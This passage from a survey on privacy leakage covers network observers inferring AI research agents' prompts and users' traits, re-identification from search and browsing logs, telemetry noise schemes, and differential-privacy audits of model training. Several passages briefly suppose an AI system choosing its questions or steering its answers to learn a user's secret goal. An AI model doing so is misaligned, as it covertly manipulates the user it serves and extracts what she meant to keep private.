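An AI research agent can turn one question into dozens of observable actions as it searches the web and reads pages to write a report. Even if the agent runs on the chemist's own computer, her internet provider can usually see the domain names of the sites it visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o guess a user's prompt from a list of the domains an agent visited, given five examples of other prompts with their lists. A language model rated how closely each guess matched the original.

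For the main set of 20 test prompts, the agent visited about 70 domains per prompt. Hiding some of these domains from the observer showed how leakage grows with the length of the record.

| Domains visible | Approximate number | Same kind of task (0 to 1) | Overall similarity (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 0.345 | 0.095 |
| 5% | 3 or 4 | 0.530 | 0.185 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.610 | 0.225 |
| 20% | 14 | 0.725 | 0.300 |
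| 40% | 28 | 0.765 | 0.350 |
| 60% | 42 | 0.765 | 0.355 |
| 80% | 56 | 0.750 | 0.415 |
| 100% | 70 | 0.770 | 0.415 |

The score for the kind of task rises quickly and is almost flat after 28 domains. Overall similarity keeps rising until about 56 domains are visible and is no higher for the full list. An observer who wants to know only what kind of task the chemist is doing therefore gains little from seeing more than 28 domains, while one who wants the details of her question benefits from seeing up to about 56. The scores are a language model's ratings and don't measure leakage in bits, but the way the task score levels off resembles the saturation in the proofs.

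Including visit times did not consistently improve the results. The task score fell from 0.770 to 0.725, while overall similarity rose from 0.415 to 0.455. With only 20 prompts, these differences may be due to chance. Timing probably adds little once the site names are known, just as it adds little to packet sizes when a service sends one token at a time.

Many of the visits were also unnecessary. Report quality was 8.54 when the agent used only a tenth of the domains and 8.55 when it used all of them. An agent could therefore visit fewer sites and leak less with almost no loss of quality. Running five decoy prompts alongside the real one also reduced leakage, lowering overall similarity from 0.415 to 0.175, but the agent had to research six questions instead of one.

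The same study measured how leakage grew over several sessions. It used an agent to research questions for 35 synthetic people, each with seven sessions of three to five questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro infer 32 traits of each person from the domains visited. The average score for occupational traits rose from 0.68 after three sessions to 0.73 after seven. For psychological traits and values it rose from 0.48 to 0.56, for demographic traits from 0.39 to 0.45, and for behaviour from 0.41 to 0.46.

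Going from three to seven sessions raised the average scores by only 7 to 17 percent. The number of traits scoring above 0.7 grew much faster. Most people had 6 to 10 such traits after three sessions and 12 to 14 after seven, with a maximum of 19. A modest improvement in scores can push many traits over a fixed threshold, so this count exaggerates how much more the observer learned. Two record lengths are too few to show whether the growth was slowing.

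Some of the high scores may not reflect leakage. The observer scored highest on health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but most American adults have health insurance and are not veterans, so a program could also do well on these traits without seeing any traffic. The researchers also wrote the questions to reflect five chosen traits of each person, and real questions might reveal those traits more slowly.

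Network traffic can also reveal which specialised assistants a person uses. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, captured traffic from the 50 most popular GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT for particular purposes. GPTs may call other services, run code or produce images, so their traffic varies more than plain-text traffic does. A classifier choosing among the 50 identified the right GPT 86.7 percent of the time. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.866, and fell to 0.848 when the traffic also included GPTs outside the monitored set.

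The researchers then inferred people's occupations from the assistants they used most. They sorted occupations into 12 groups and counted a result as correct if the true group was among the top three guesses. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The method was right for 73.9 percent of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and for 58.9 percent across all jobs.

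Accuracy was 69.1 percent for 49 real people, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way because the sample was so small. The test relied on which assistants these people said they preferred, not on captured traffic, so it covered only part of the attack. For both simulated and real users, accuracy rose with the number of different assistants in a person's history.

Pouryousef and colleagues measured similar growth within a single job. Teams of agents worked on one of ten kinds of task, such as bug fixing or contract analysis, while the observer saw the encrypted traffic of one or more team members. When all the agents could talk to one another, the observer's accuracy rose from 66.5 percent with one visible agent to 84.3 percent with up to four. When a central planner coordinated the team, it rose from 78.0 to 85.9 percent. The planner's traffic reflects the whole job, which may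 be why seeing more agents helped less.

Without packet sizes or data volumes, the classifier still identified the task 54.0 percent of the time in the first arrangement and 58.7 percent in the second, compared with 10 percent by chance. The rhythm of a team's work, such as its pauses and the number of exchanges, therefore reveals a good deal about the task. However, the agents ran on the researchers' own equipment, and a classifier trained on one arrangement was right 52 percent of the time on the other, compared with 83 percent on the arrangement it was trained on. An observer who doesn't know how a company has set up its agents would probably do worse than the main figures suggest.

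### Search, browsing and chat records

The best-known case of a long query record identifying someone dates from August 2006. The internet company AOL published about 20 million searches that some 650,000 people had made over three months. It had replaced users' names with numbers but kept each user's searches linked. Reporters at the *New York Times* traced user 4417749 to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people named Arnold.

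Her searches also included hand tremors and bipolar disorder, which might suggest that she was ill, but she told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for her friends. So the record revealed who she was but could easily have misled a reader about why she was searching. The reporters picked her case because they could solve it, so it does not show how many other users they could have identified.

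Olejnik, Castelluccia and Janc (2012), in *Why Johnny Can't Browse in Peace*, collected partial browsing histories from 368,284 people by testing which pages their browsers had visited. Of these histories, 69 percent were unique, and the share rose to 97 percent among people with at least four detected sites. Testing for 50 pages was enough to single out 42 percent of the people, and testing for 500 raised this to 70 percent.

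A browsing history that is unique in one period helps an observer re-identify someone only if that person's later browsing resembles it. Bird, Segall and Lopatka (2020) repeated the study with two weeks of data from about 52,000 Firefox users and also tested re-identification. They recognised about half of the users who had visited at least 50 different domains, and more than 80 percent of those who had visited at least 150. Records from other sources can be just as distinctive. Jeong and colleagues cite a study by Oliveira and colleagues in which four domains were enough to re-identify most users.

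Identifying one person among 368,284 takes 18.5 bits, but those bits need not reveal anything about the person's purpose. If each person recorded 40 coin tosses, almost every record would be unique, but none would reveal anything about its owner's plans. Similarly, the chemist's hobbies and local news could make her browsing unique among all customers without revealing whether her membrane was for a fuel cell. Uniqueness matters to her mainly because it lets an observer link streams she meant to keep separate, such as queries from two accounts.

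Chatbot logs show users' purposes more clearly, because people often explain what they want. *Privacy in the Era of Large Language Models* (More, 2025) describes an analysis of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. More than 70 percent of the conversations contained sensitive information. Software that searches for personal identifiers often failed in contexts such as medical histories and job applications, where a passage can reveal a lot without a name or telephone number.

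This figure is a share of conversations, so it doesn't show how much more the tenth conversation reveals about a person than the first. A person who asks for help with a job application states a goal outright, so that single conversation may reveal far more about the goal than many small cues would.

People in WildChat got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers collect and publish their conversations. Someone with a trade secret, such as the chemist, would be less likely to accept those terms. Users who did accept may also have been more careful than usual, or may have used the service for things they didn't want on their own accounts. It is therefore hard to guess whether the WildChat data overstate or understate how much people usually disclose.

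The logs also rarely record what the user was trying to do. A researcher can label a conversation "medical", but the log usually doesn't show whether the user was a patient, a patient's friend or a novelist. Without knowing the true goal, researchers can't calculate how often an observer would guess it correctly. Measuring this would require people to state their goals separately, before or after a long series of ordinary queries.

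### Devices that report the same value every day

Telemetry collects repeated observations from a device. A browser maker that wants to know how many people use a certain home page may have every browser send a yes-or-no answer each day. To protect individual users, the browser can give a wrong answer with some probability. The company can still estimate the total because it knows how often the answers are wrong. But if the browser draws fresh noise every day, the company can also work out an individual user's answer by taking the majority over many days.

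Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014) designed a system called RAPPOR to limit what repeated reports can reveal about a user's true answer, and Google used it in its Chrome browser. The user's device stores one noisy version of the true answer and bases every report on it, adding fresh noise each time. Any number of reports together can't reveal more about the true answer than the stored version does.

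If the stored answer is right with probability 0.75 and each report matches it with probability 0.75, a single report is right 62.5 percent of the time. The table compares this system with one that draws fresh noise each day and has the same accuracy per report, for a user equally likely to have either answer.

| Daily reports | Observer is right, fresh noise | Observer is right, stored answer |
|---|---|---|
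| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 78.3% | 72.6% |
| 99 | over 99% | 75.0% |

With a stored answer, the observer can be right at most 75 percent of the time, and the mutual information is at most 0.19 bits. RAPPOR also adds fresh noise to each report to make the device harder to identify. It encodes an answer as a long string of bits, and if the device sent the same noisy string every day, that string would identify the device almost as well as a serial number.

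A stored answer protects only a value that stays the same. If a device reports how many minutes someone used an app, the value changes daily, and each new value needs its own noisy answer. Averaging these answers then reveals the person's habits. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) describes a method developed at Microsoft to address this problem. Each device picks a rounding boundary at random and reuses it, so small changes in the value usually lead to the same stored answer. Microsoft used the method to collect app-usage statistics from millions of Windows devices.

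In *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) studied the software on a Mac and found that each report had a privacy loss of 1 or 2. The system allowed several reports a day, with a total loss of up to 16 across four kinds of data, including emoji and new words, and it renewed this privacy budget daily.

A privacy loss of 16 allows the odds between two possibilities to change by a factor of about 8.9 million. Under basic composition, 30 days at the maximum add up to 480, so the formal guarantee provides almost no protection after the first day. That total is what the rules permitted. The researchers had no access to Apple's collected data and did not measure what the company could infer about anyone.

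Apple disputed the result, objecting to adding up the losses from different kinds of data and saying that it kept no identifiers connecting the reports to a user. If the reports are unlinked, an observer can't combine a month of them into one person's record. But this protection depends on how Apple handles the data after it arrives, whereas the noise protects users even if the company later decides to link their reports.

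## Worst-case bounds compared with true leakage and with attacks

A composition bound gives the most that a stream of queries could leak, which may be more than it actually leaks. Calculating the exact leakage is practical only for small systems, but a successful attack shows the minimum. Several studies allow a bound to be compared with either the exact leakage or the result of an attack.

### Timing a small circuit

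Backes and Köpf calculated the exact leakage of a circuit that raises numbers to a secret power, as some encryption schemes do to decrypt messages. They simulated the circuit with short keys, recorded its running time in clock ticks for every combination of key and message, and worked out what an attacker could infer from the times alone. To keep the calculation manageable, they covered only one, two, three and an unlimited number of timings, and assumed that circuits with longer keys behave the same way.

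The first timing revealed almost half of the information in the key. Later timings revealed much less, although the whole key eventually leaked. Under the additive bound, every later timing could reveal as much as the first, so the attacker could learn the whole key after three timings.

An attacker who can choose the messages learns far more. Köpf and Basin found that a second timing can then reveal everything about the key that the first did not. For this attacker, the additive bound for two timings is exact when capped at the size of the key.

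The difference between these two attackers also measures how well blinding works, because blinding stops the attacker from choosing messages. For this circuit, blinding slows the leak but does not reduce the total amount leaked.

### Unknown, known and chosen inputs

Backes and Köpf prove that, in systems without measurement errors, an observer who chooses the inputs can learn at least as much from any number of measurements as one who only knows them. An observer who knows the inputs learns at least as much as one who does not, because knowing them is extra information, which never raises uncertainty on average. An observer who chooses can pick the most revealing list of inputs, which reveals at least as much as a random list.

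Their example shows that the differences can be real. There are four equally likely keys and two possible messages. One message separates keys 1 and 2 from keys 3 and 4, and the other separates keys 2 and 3 from keys 1 and 4. If someone else picks the messages at random, the exact leakage in bits is:

| Measurements | Messages unknown | Messages known | Messages chosen by the observer |
|---|---|---|---|
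| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 1.88 | 2 |
| Unlimited | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2 |

An observer who chooses the messages can learn the key by sending each of the two messages once. An observer who knows the messages but can't choose them learns the key only once both have been sent. An observer who doesn't know the messages can never tell key 1 from key 3, because both keys produce each response half the time.

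The chemist faces all three kinds of observer. Someone who times her encrypted traffic does not know what the system asked her. A provider that reads the conversation can see the questions. A system that picks its questions to find out about her membrane is choosing the inputs. A leakage limit calculated for the network observer therefore does not limit what the provider can learn.

### Ten uses of one channel

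Kawamoto and colleagues give an example in which a bound can be checked against the exact leakage. An observer tries to guess a secret that has three possible values, with prior probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The two likely values have very similar rows in the channel table. After ten independent observations, the exact min-entropy leakage is 0.132 bits, so the chance of a correct guess has risen from 50 to 54.8 percent.

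The maximal leakages of the ten observations add up to 4.11 bits. This is 31 times the true leakage, and more than four times the 1 bit the observer would gain by learning the secret with certainty.

Their bound for unequal priors would be even worse if one applied it directly. The most likely secret is 50 times as probable as the least likely one, so the nine correction terms alone come to 51 bits. Kawamoto and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the rare secret and adding a small allowance for it at the end. Their limit is then the sum of three parts:

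- 0.454 bits for the leakage of ten single observations
- 0.262 bits for the remaining difference between 0.50 and 0.49
- 0.028 bits for the secret they left out

The total of 0.744 bits would allow the observer to be right 83.8 percent of the time. That is still far above the true figure, but it rules out certainty. In their tests on randomly generated channels, the gap between the upper and lower bounds widened with the number of observations.

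### Repeated messages through Crowds

Kawamoto and colleagues also applied their bounds to Crowds, a protocol that hides who sent a message. They simulated 25 users with mobile devices. When users move, a message's route breaks and the sender has to run the protocol again, which gives the attacker another observation. The attacker controls one user and the destination server, and may name two suspects.

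At five runs, the channel table was already too large for an exact calculation to be practical. The bounds go up to nine runs, so those for the longer streams can't be compared with the true leakage. This problem is common, because bounds are most useful for systems whose leakage is too hard to calculate.

Exact values are easy to calculate for the simpler Crowds network described earlier, with its 20 equally likely senders. If the same person keeps sending and the attacker makes one guess at the end, the results are:

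| Runs | Chance of naming the sender | Exact min-entropy leakage | Sum over single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.8% | 3.23 bits | 3.23 bits |
| 2 | 46.8% | 3.23 bits | 6.45 bits |
| 3 | 57.8% | 3.53 bits | 9.68 bits |
| 4 | 68.8% | 3.78 bits | 12.91 bits |
| 5 | 77.1% | 3.95 bits | 16.13 bits |

The attacker can gain at most log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. A single run provides three quarters of that, so the sum of the per-run leakages exceeds the maximum after two runs. As with the circuit, most of the leakage comes from the first observation, and multiplying the leakage from one run by five would greatly overestimate the leakage from five runs. The later runs still put the sender at greater risk, since they raise the attacker's chance of naming her from under a half to more than three quarters.

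### Audits of private training

Researchers have compared bounds with attacks most thoroughly for machine learning with differential privacy. The usual training method, DP-SGD, can take thousands of small steps. Each step takes a random sample of the training records, calculates how each record would change the model, limits the size of each change, and adds random noise to the combined result. The steps are adaptive because each one starts from the model produced by the previous step.

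The secret is whether a particular record was in the training data. Composition bounds the total privacy loss over all the steps by *ε*, with a small failure probability *δ*. This bound holds for any attacker, including one who sees the model after every step.

An audit measures a lower limit on the true privacy loss. The auditors train many models with a planted record and many without it, then run an attack that guesses which models had the record. Suppose the attack answers "present" for 50 percent of the models with the record and 1 percent of those without it. The ratio is 50, so if *δ* is negligible, the true loss must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9.

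The number of models limits the loss an audit can demonstrate. If an attack produces no false alarms on 200 models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level, so counting errors can't demonstrate a loss above about 4.2. Many auditors demonstrate larger losses by assuming that the attack's errors follow the pattern for two overlapping normal distributions. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues, 2026) considers this a good approximation for DP-SGD. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) warns that the assumption can inflate the result and gives cases in which it does not formally apply.

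Dorseuil and colleagues found a more basic mistake in many published audits. An attack gives each model a score and answers "present" if the score is above some threshold. Auditors often tried many thresholds and reported the one that gave the highest loss, without correcting for this selection. In simulations with a known true loss, the reported lower limit exceeded the true loss in up to 19.4 percent of audits, although the stated confidence level allowed only 5 percent.

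They then repeated the main experiments of six earlier audits and calculated the results with valid methods. The table gives the best valid lower bound for four kinds of attack.

| What the attacker sees | What the attacker controls | Proven loss 1 | Proven loss 4 | Highest loss shown here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | The planted record's effect on each step | 0.04 | 1.84 | 5.38 (proven: 8) |
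| Final model | The planted record's effect on each step | 0.49 | 3.01 | 6.60 (proven: 8) |
| Final model | The starting point of training | 0.16 | 2.74 | 8.06 (proven: 10) |
| Final model | Only the planted record | 0.20 | 0.88 | 1.10 (proven: 8) |

For the attacker who sees every step, the correction lowered the audit's figure from 6.83 to a valid 5.38 when the proven loss was 8. This more than doubled the gap between the audit and the proof, which had looked almost exact under the usual method. At a proven loss of 1, the figure fell from 0.54 to 0.04, so the audit demonstrated almost nothing. The valid methods are cautious, however. In the simulations, they overestimated the loss in fewer than 1 in 200 audits, so somewhat higher figures may be justified.

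An attacker who controls only the planted record demonstrates much less. A privacy loss of 8 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 3,000, while a loss of 1.10 allows a factor of 3. An attacker who starts from even odds could end up 99.97 percent sure in the first case but only 75 percent sure in the second.

The final model can be unsafe to publish when the proven loss is high. If the attacker also controls the starting point of training, the final model's loss is at least 8.06, against a proven limit of 10. The general limit has to cover such cases, so no proof could lower it to 1.10 without further assumptions, for example about how training starts.

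In a single training run, an attacker who sees every step can learn at least as much as one who sees only the final model, because the last step reveals that model. Yet in the table, an attack on the final model demonstrated a loss of 6.60, and an attack on every step only 5.38. These figures are lower limits, so their order need not match the order of the true losses. The two audits also used different data and models, and the figures depend partly on how many models the auditors trained.

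### Cheap audits and a filter against attacks

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023) developed an audit that needs only one training run instead of hundreds. The auditors create thousands of records, toss a coin to decide whether to include each one in the training data, and count how many tosses an attacker guesses correctly. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated such an audit with 5,000 records and an attacker who saw every training step, it demonstrated a privacy loss of about 3.1, compared with a proven upper bound of 8. A later method of analysis raised this to 4.39 using the same procedure, so part of the original gap came from the earlier statistical analysis.

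*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) contrasts one-run audits with older audits that use many runs. With the right pair of datasets and enough runs, the older audits can get arbitrarily close to the true loss. Steinke and colleagues left open how close a one-run audit can get. In either type of audit, a poor choice of planted records or guessing method makes the demonstrated loss too low.

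Modi and colleagues studied attackers who see only the final model and can plant only ordinary training examples, such as an image with the wrong label. When the proven bound on the loss was 10, six such attacks on image classifiers demonstrated losses from 0.47 to 3.46. They then added a filter to the training software that regularly looks for the examples with the most unusual effect on the model and stops using them, which removes up to about a tenth of the data by the end of training.

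With the filter, the same six attacks demonstrated losses between 0 and 0.69, and the models' accuracy on test images fell by less than one percentage point. The proven loss stayed at 10 because the filter's decision on each example depends only on that example's content and the current model. Two training sets that differ in one record therefore still differ in at most one record after filtering.

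Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have reduced the true loss, or may have defeated these particular attacks while others would still succeed. The filter removes unusual examples, which are the kind auditors plant because they are easy to detect. Attacks the researchers designed with the filter in mind also demonstrated less loss with the filter than without it. That makes a reduction in true loss more plausible, but a demonstrated loss of zero still allows any true loss up to 10.

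The chemist's provider reads every query, so the relevant attacker for her is the one who sees every step. She can't count on the extra protection that sometimes comes from publishing only a final result. But nobody has designed her questions to reveal as much as possible, unless the system is steering her with its answers.

### Reusing one test set

Machine-learning developers also make many adaptive queries about a fixed secret: the test-set answers they are not supposed to use in training. Each time they test a model, the score reveals a little about those answers, and they use it to decide what to try next. If they learn enough about the test set this way, their models will do better on it than on new examples, which is called overfitting.

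When developers choose their models in advance, the error bound grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. With 1,000 models and 10,000 test examples, standard probability bounds put every model's score within 2.3 percentage points of its true accuracy, with 95 percent confidence.

Adaptive choice can be much worse. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on competition leaderboards that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose each test question has two possible answers. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random answers. By luck, about half of the lists score above 50 percent. The attacker keeps those and reverses every answer in the others, so that all the lists are slightly better than chance on this test set. The final submission gives each question the answer that most of the lists give.

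A list of 10,000 random answers typically differs from 50 percent by about 0.4 points. The majority of 1,000 such lists is right about

$$\Phi\!\left(0.8\sqrt{\frac{1000}{10000}}\right)\approx 60\%$$

of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On new questions it would be right half the time, so it overfits by 10 points. With 10,000 random lists, it would score 79 percent. Only the last submission has to depend on earlier scores.

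Overfitting can also be expressed in bits. Russo and Zou (2016), in *Controlling Bias in Adaptive Data Analysis Using Information Theory*, showed that if the choice of the final model depends on the test set through *I* bits of mutual information, the average overfitting on *n* examples is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{I\ln 2}{2n}}$$

For 10,000 examples, overfitting by 1 point requires at least 2.9 bits, and overfitting by 10 points requires at least 289 bits. But each score has 10,001 possible values and can carry up to 13.3 bits, so the additive bound does not rule out learning all 10,000 answers from 753 scores.

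### Why benchmarks lasted longer than predicted

Studies of real developers found much less overfitting than in these worst cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best model. Entrants can repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data during a competition, but the organisers use another part only once, to determine the final ranking. The paper compared the two sets of scores and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

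*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers on new images collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and developers had reused its test images for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

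But models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones, and each one-point gain on the old set came with a gain of slightly more than one point on the new set. If developers had increasingly been fitting their models to the old images, recent gains should have been smaller on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder. Someone comparing only the two accuracies would have mistaken this difference in difficulty for an effect of reusing the test set.

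One explanation for the small amount of overfitting is that developers submit similar models. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found that ImageNet models agreed with one another far more than their accuracy alone would imply. If two models are each right 75 percent of the time and their errors are unrelated, exactly one of them will be right on 37.5 percent of the images. If exactly one is right on only 10 percent, chance differences between their scores are about half as large, so picking the higher-scoring model causes less overfitting to the test set.

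Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proposed another explanation in *The Advantages of Multiple Classes for Reducing Overfitting from Test Set Reuse*. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when there are only two categories, but it leaves 999 possibilities in ImageNet, which has 1,000. They proved that the worst possible overfitting falls as the number of categories rises, roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of that number as long as there are not too many submissions.

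A simpler reason is that few developers try to extract the answers. Most submit models that they expect to work well and use the scores to choose among them. They have no reason to submit the random lists in Blum and Hardt's attack, which are useless as models.

These results are only partly reassuring about secrets that concern people. The developers had good intentions, but a provider or its system may be trying to infer the secret. Such secrets can also be much smaller. A test set contains thousands of answers, and 2.9 bits about it can produce at most 1 point of overfitting. The chemist is hiding only 1 bit, which of two goals she has, so a leak that would hardly affect a benchmark could reveal all of it.

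Similarity protects her mainly when she repeats a text word for word. If she writes new questions about the same membrane, each can provide a new clue, much as new keys revealed more about the firms' disguised prices.

### Why bounds and findings differ

Redundant queries and saturation can both make a bound exceed the true leakage. Both do so for nine of the chemist's queries, where the guessing measures sum to 2.37 bits but the true leakage is 0.55 bits. Capping the sum at 1 bit, the size of her secret, removes 1.37 bits of the gap. The other 0.45 bits remain because her cues partly repeat or cancel one another.

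This kind of gap is real protection, because even a perfect observer could not learn more from the same queries. But it lasts only while the queries stay similar. A new kind of question, such as one about catalysts, can make leakage rise again after it has levelled off.

A weak attacker produces a gap that looks the same but gives no lasting protection. Suppose a classifier reads the chemist's messages and misreads one cue in five. Each cue it records points to her true goal with probability 0.56 instead of 0.6. After nine queries, it identifies her goal correctly 64 percent of the time, while a classifier that read every cue correctly would do so 73 percent of the time. An auditor who tested only the weaker classifier would measure 0.37 bits of leakage instead of 0.55. If the provider keeps the messages, it can run a better classifier on them years later.

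Comparing attacks can help separate these causes. If a stronger attack on the same data recovers more, the weaker attack's limitations caused part of the gap. If several very different attacks stop at the same level, saturation becomes more likely, although the attacks may share a weakness. Only an exact calculation can determine the cause, so small circuits and artificial channels, where such a calculation is feasible, remain useful.

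All these causes leave the bound above the true leakage. A bound can be too low only if it was computed for the wrong channel, because the calculation left out something the observer sees or assumed behaviour that does not occur. Suppose a provider certifies the chemist's messages by measuring only whether they mention heat or salt. As calculated earlier, an observer of nine messages can then be right at most 79.2 percent of the time. If the units she uses in each message are a second, independent cue of the same strength, the observer has 18 cues and is right 80.1 percent of the time. The theorem is still correct, but the provider applied it to a channel that omits the units.

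The same thing happens when software does not do what its proof assumes. Dorseuil and colleagues list wrongly calibrated noise and faulty random sampling among the errors that have made private training leak more than its stated limit. An audit can reveal such an error by demonstrating a loss above the proven limit. Its statistics have to be valid, because the common practice of reporting the best threshold could flag up to one correct program in five as faulty. An audit that stays below the limit does not show that the channel was right, since the attack may have been too weak to expose an error.
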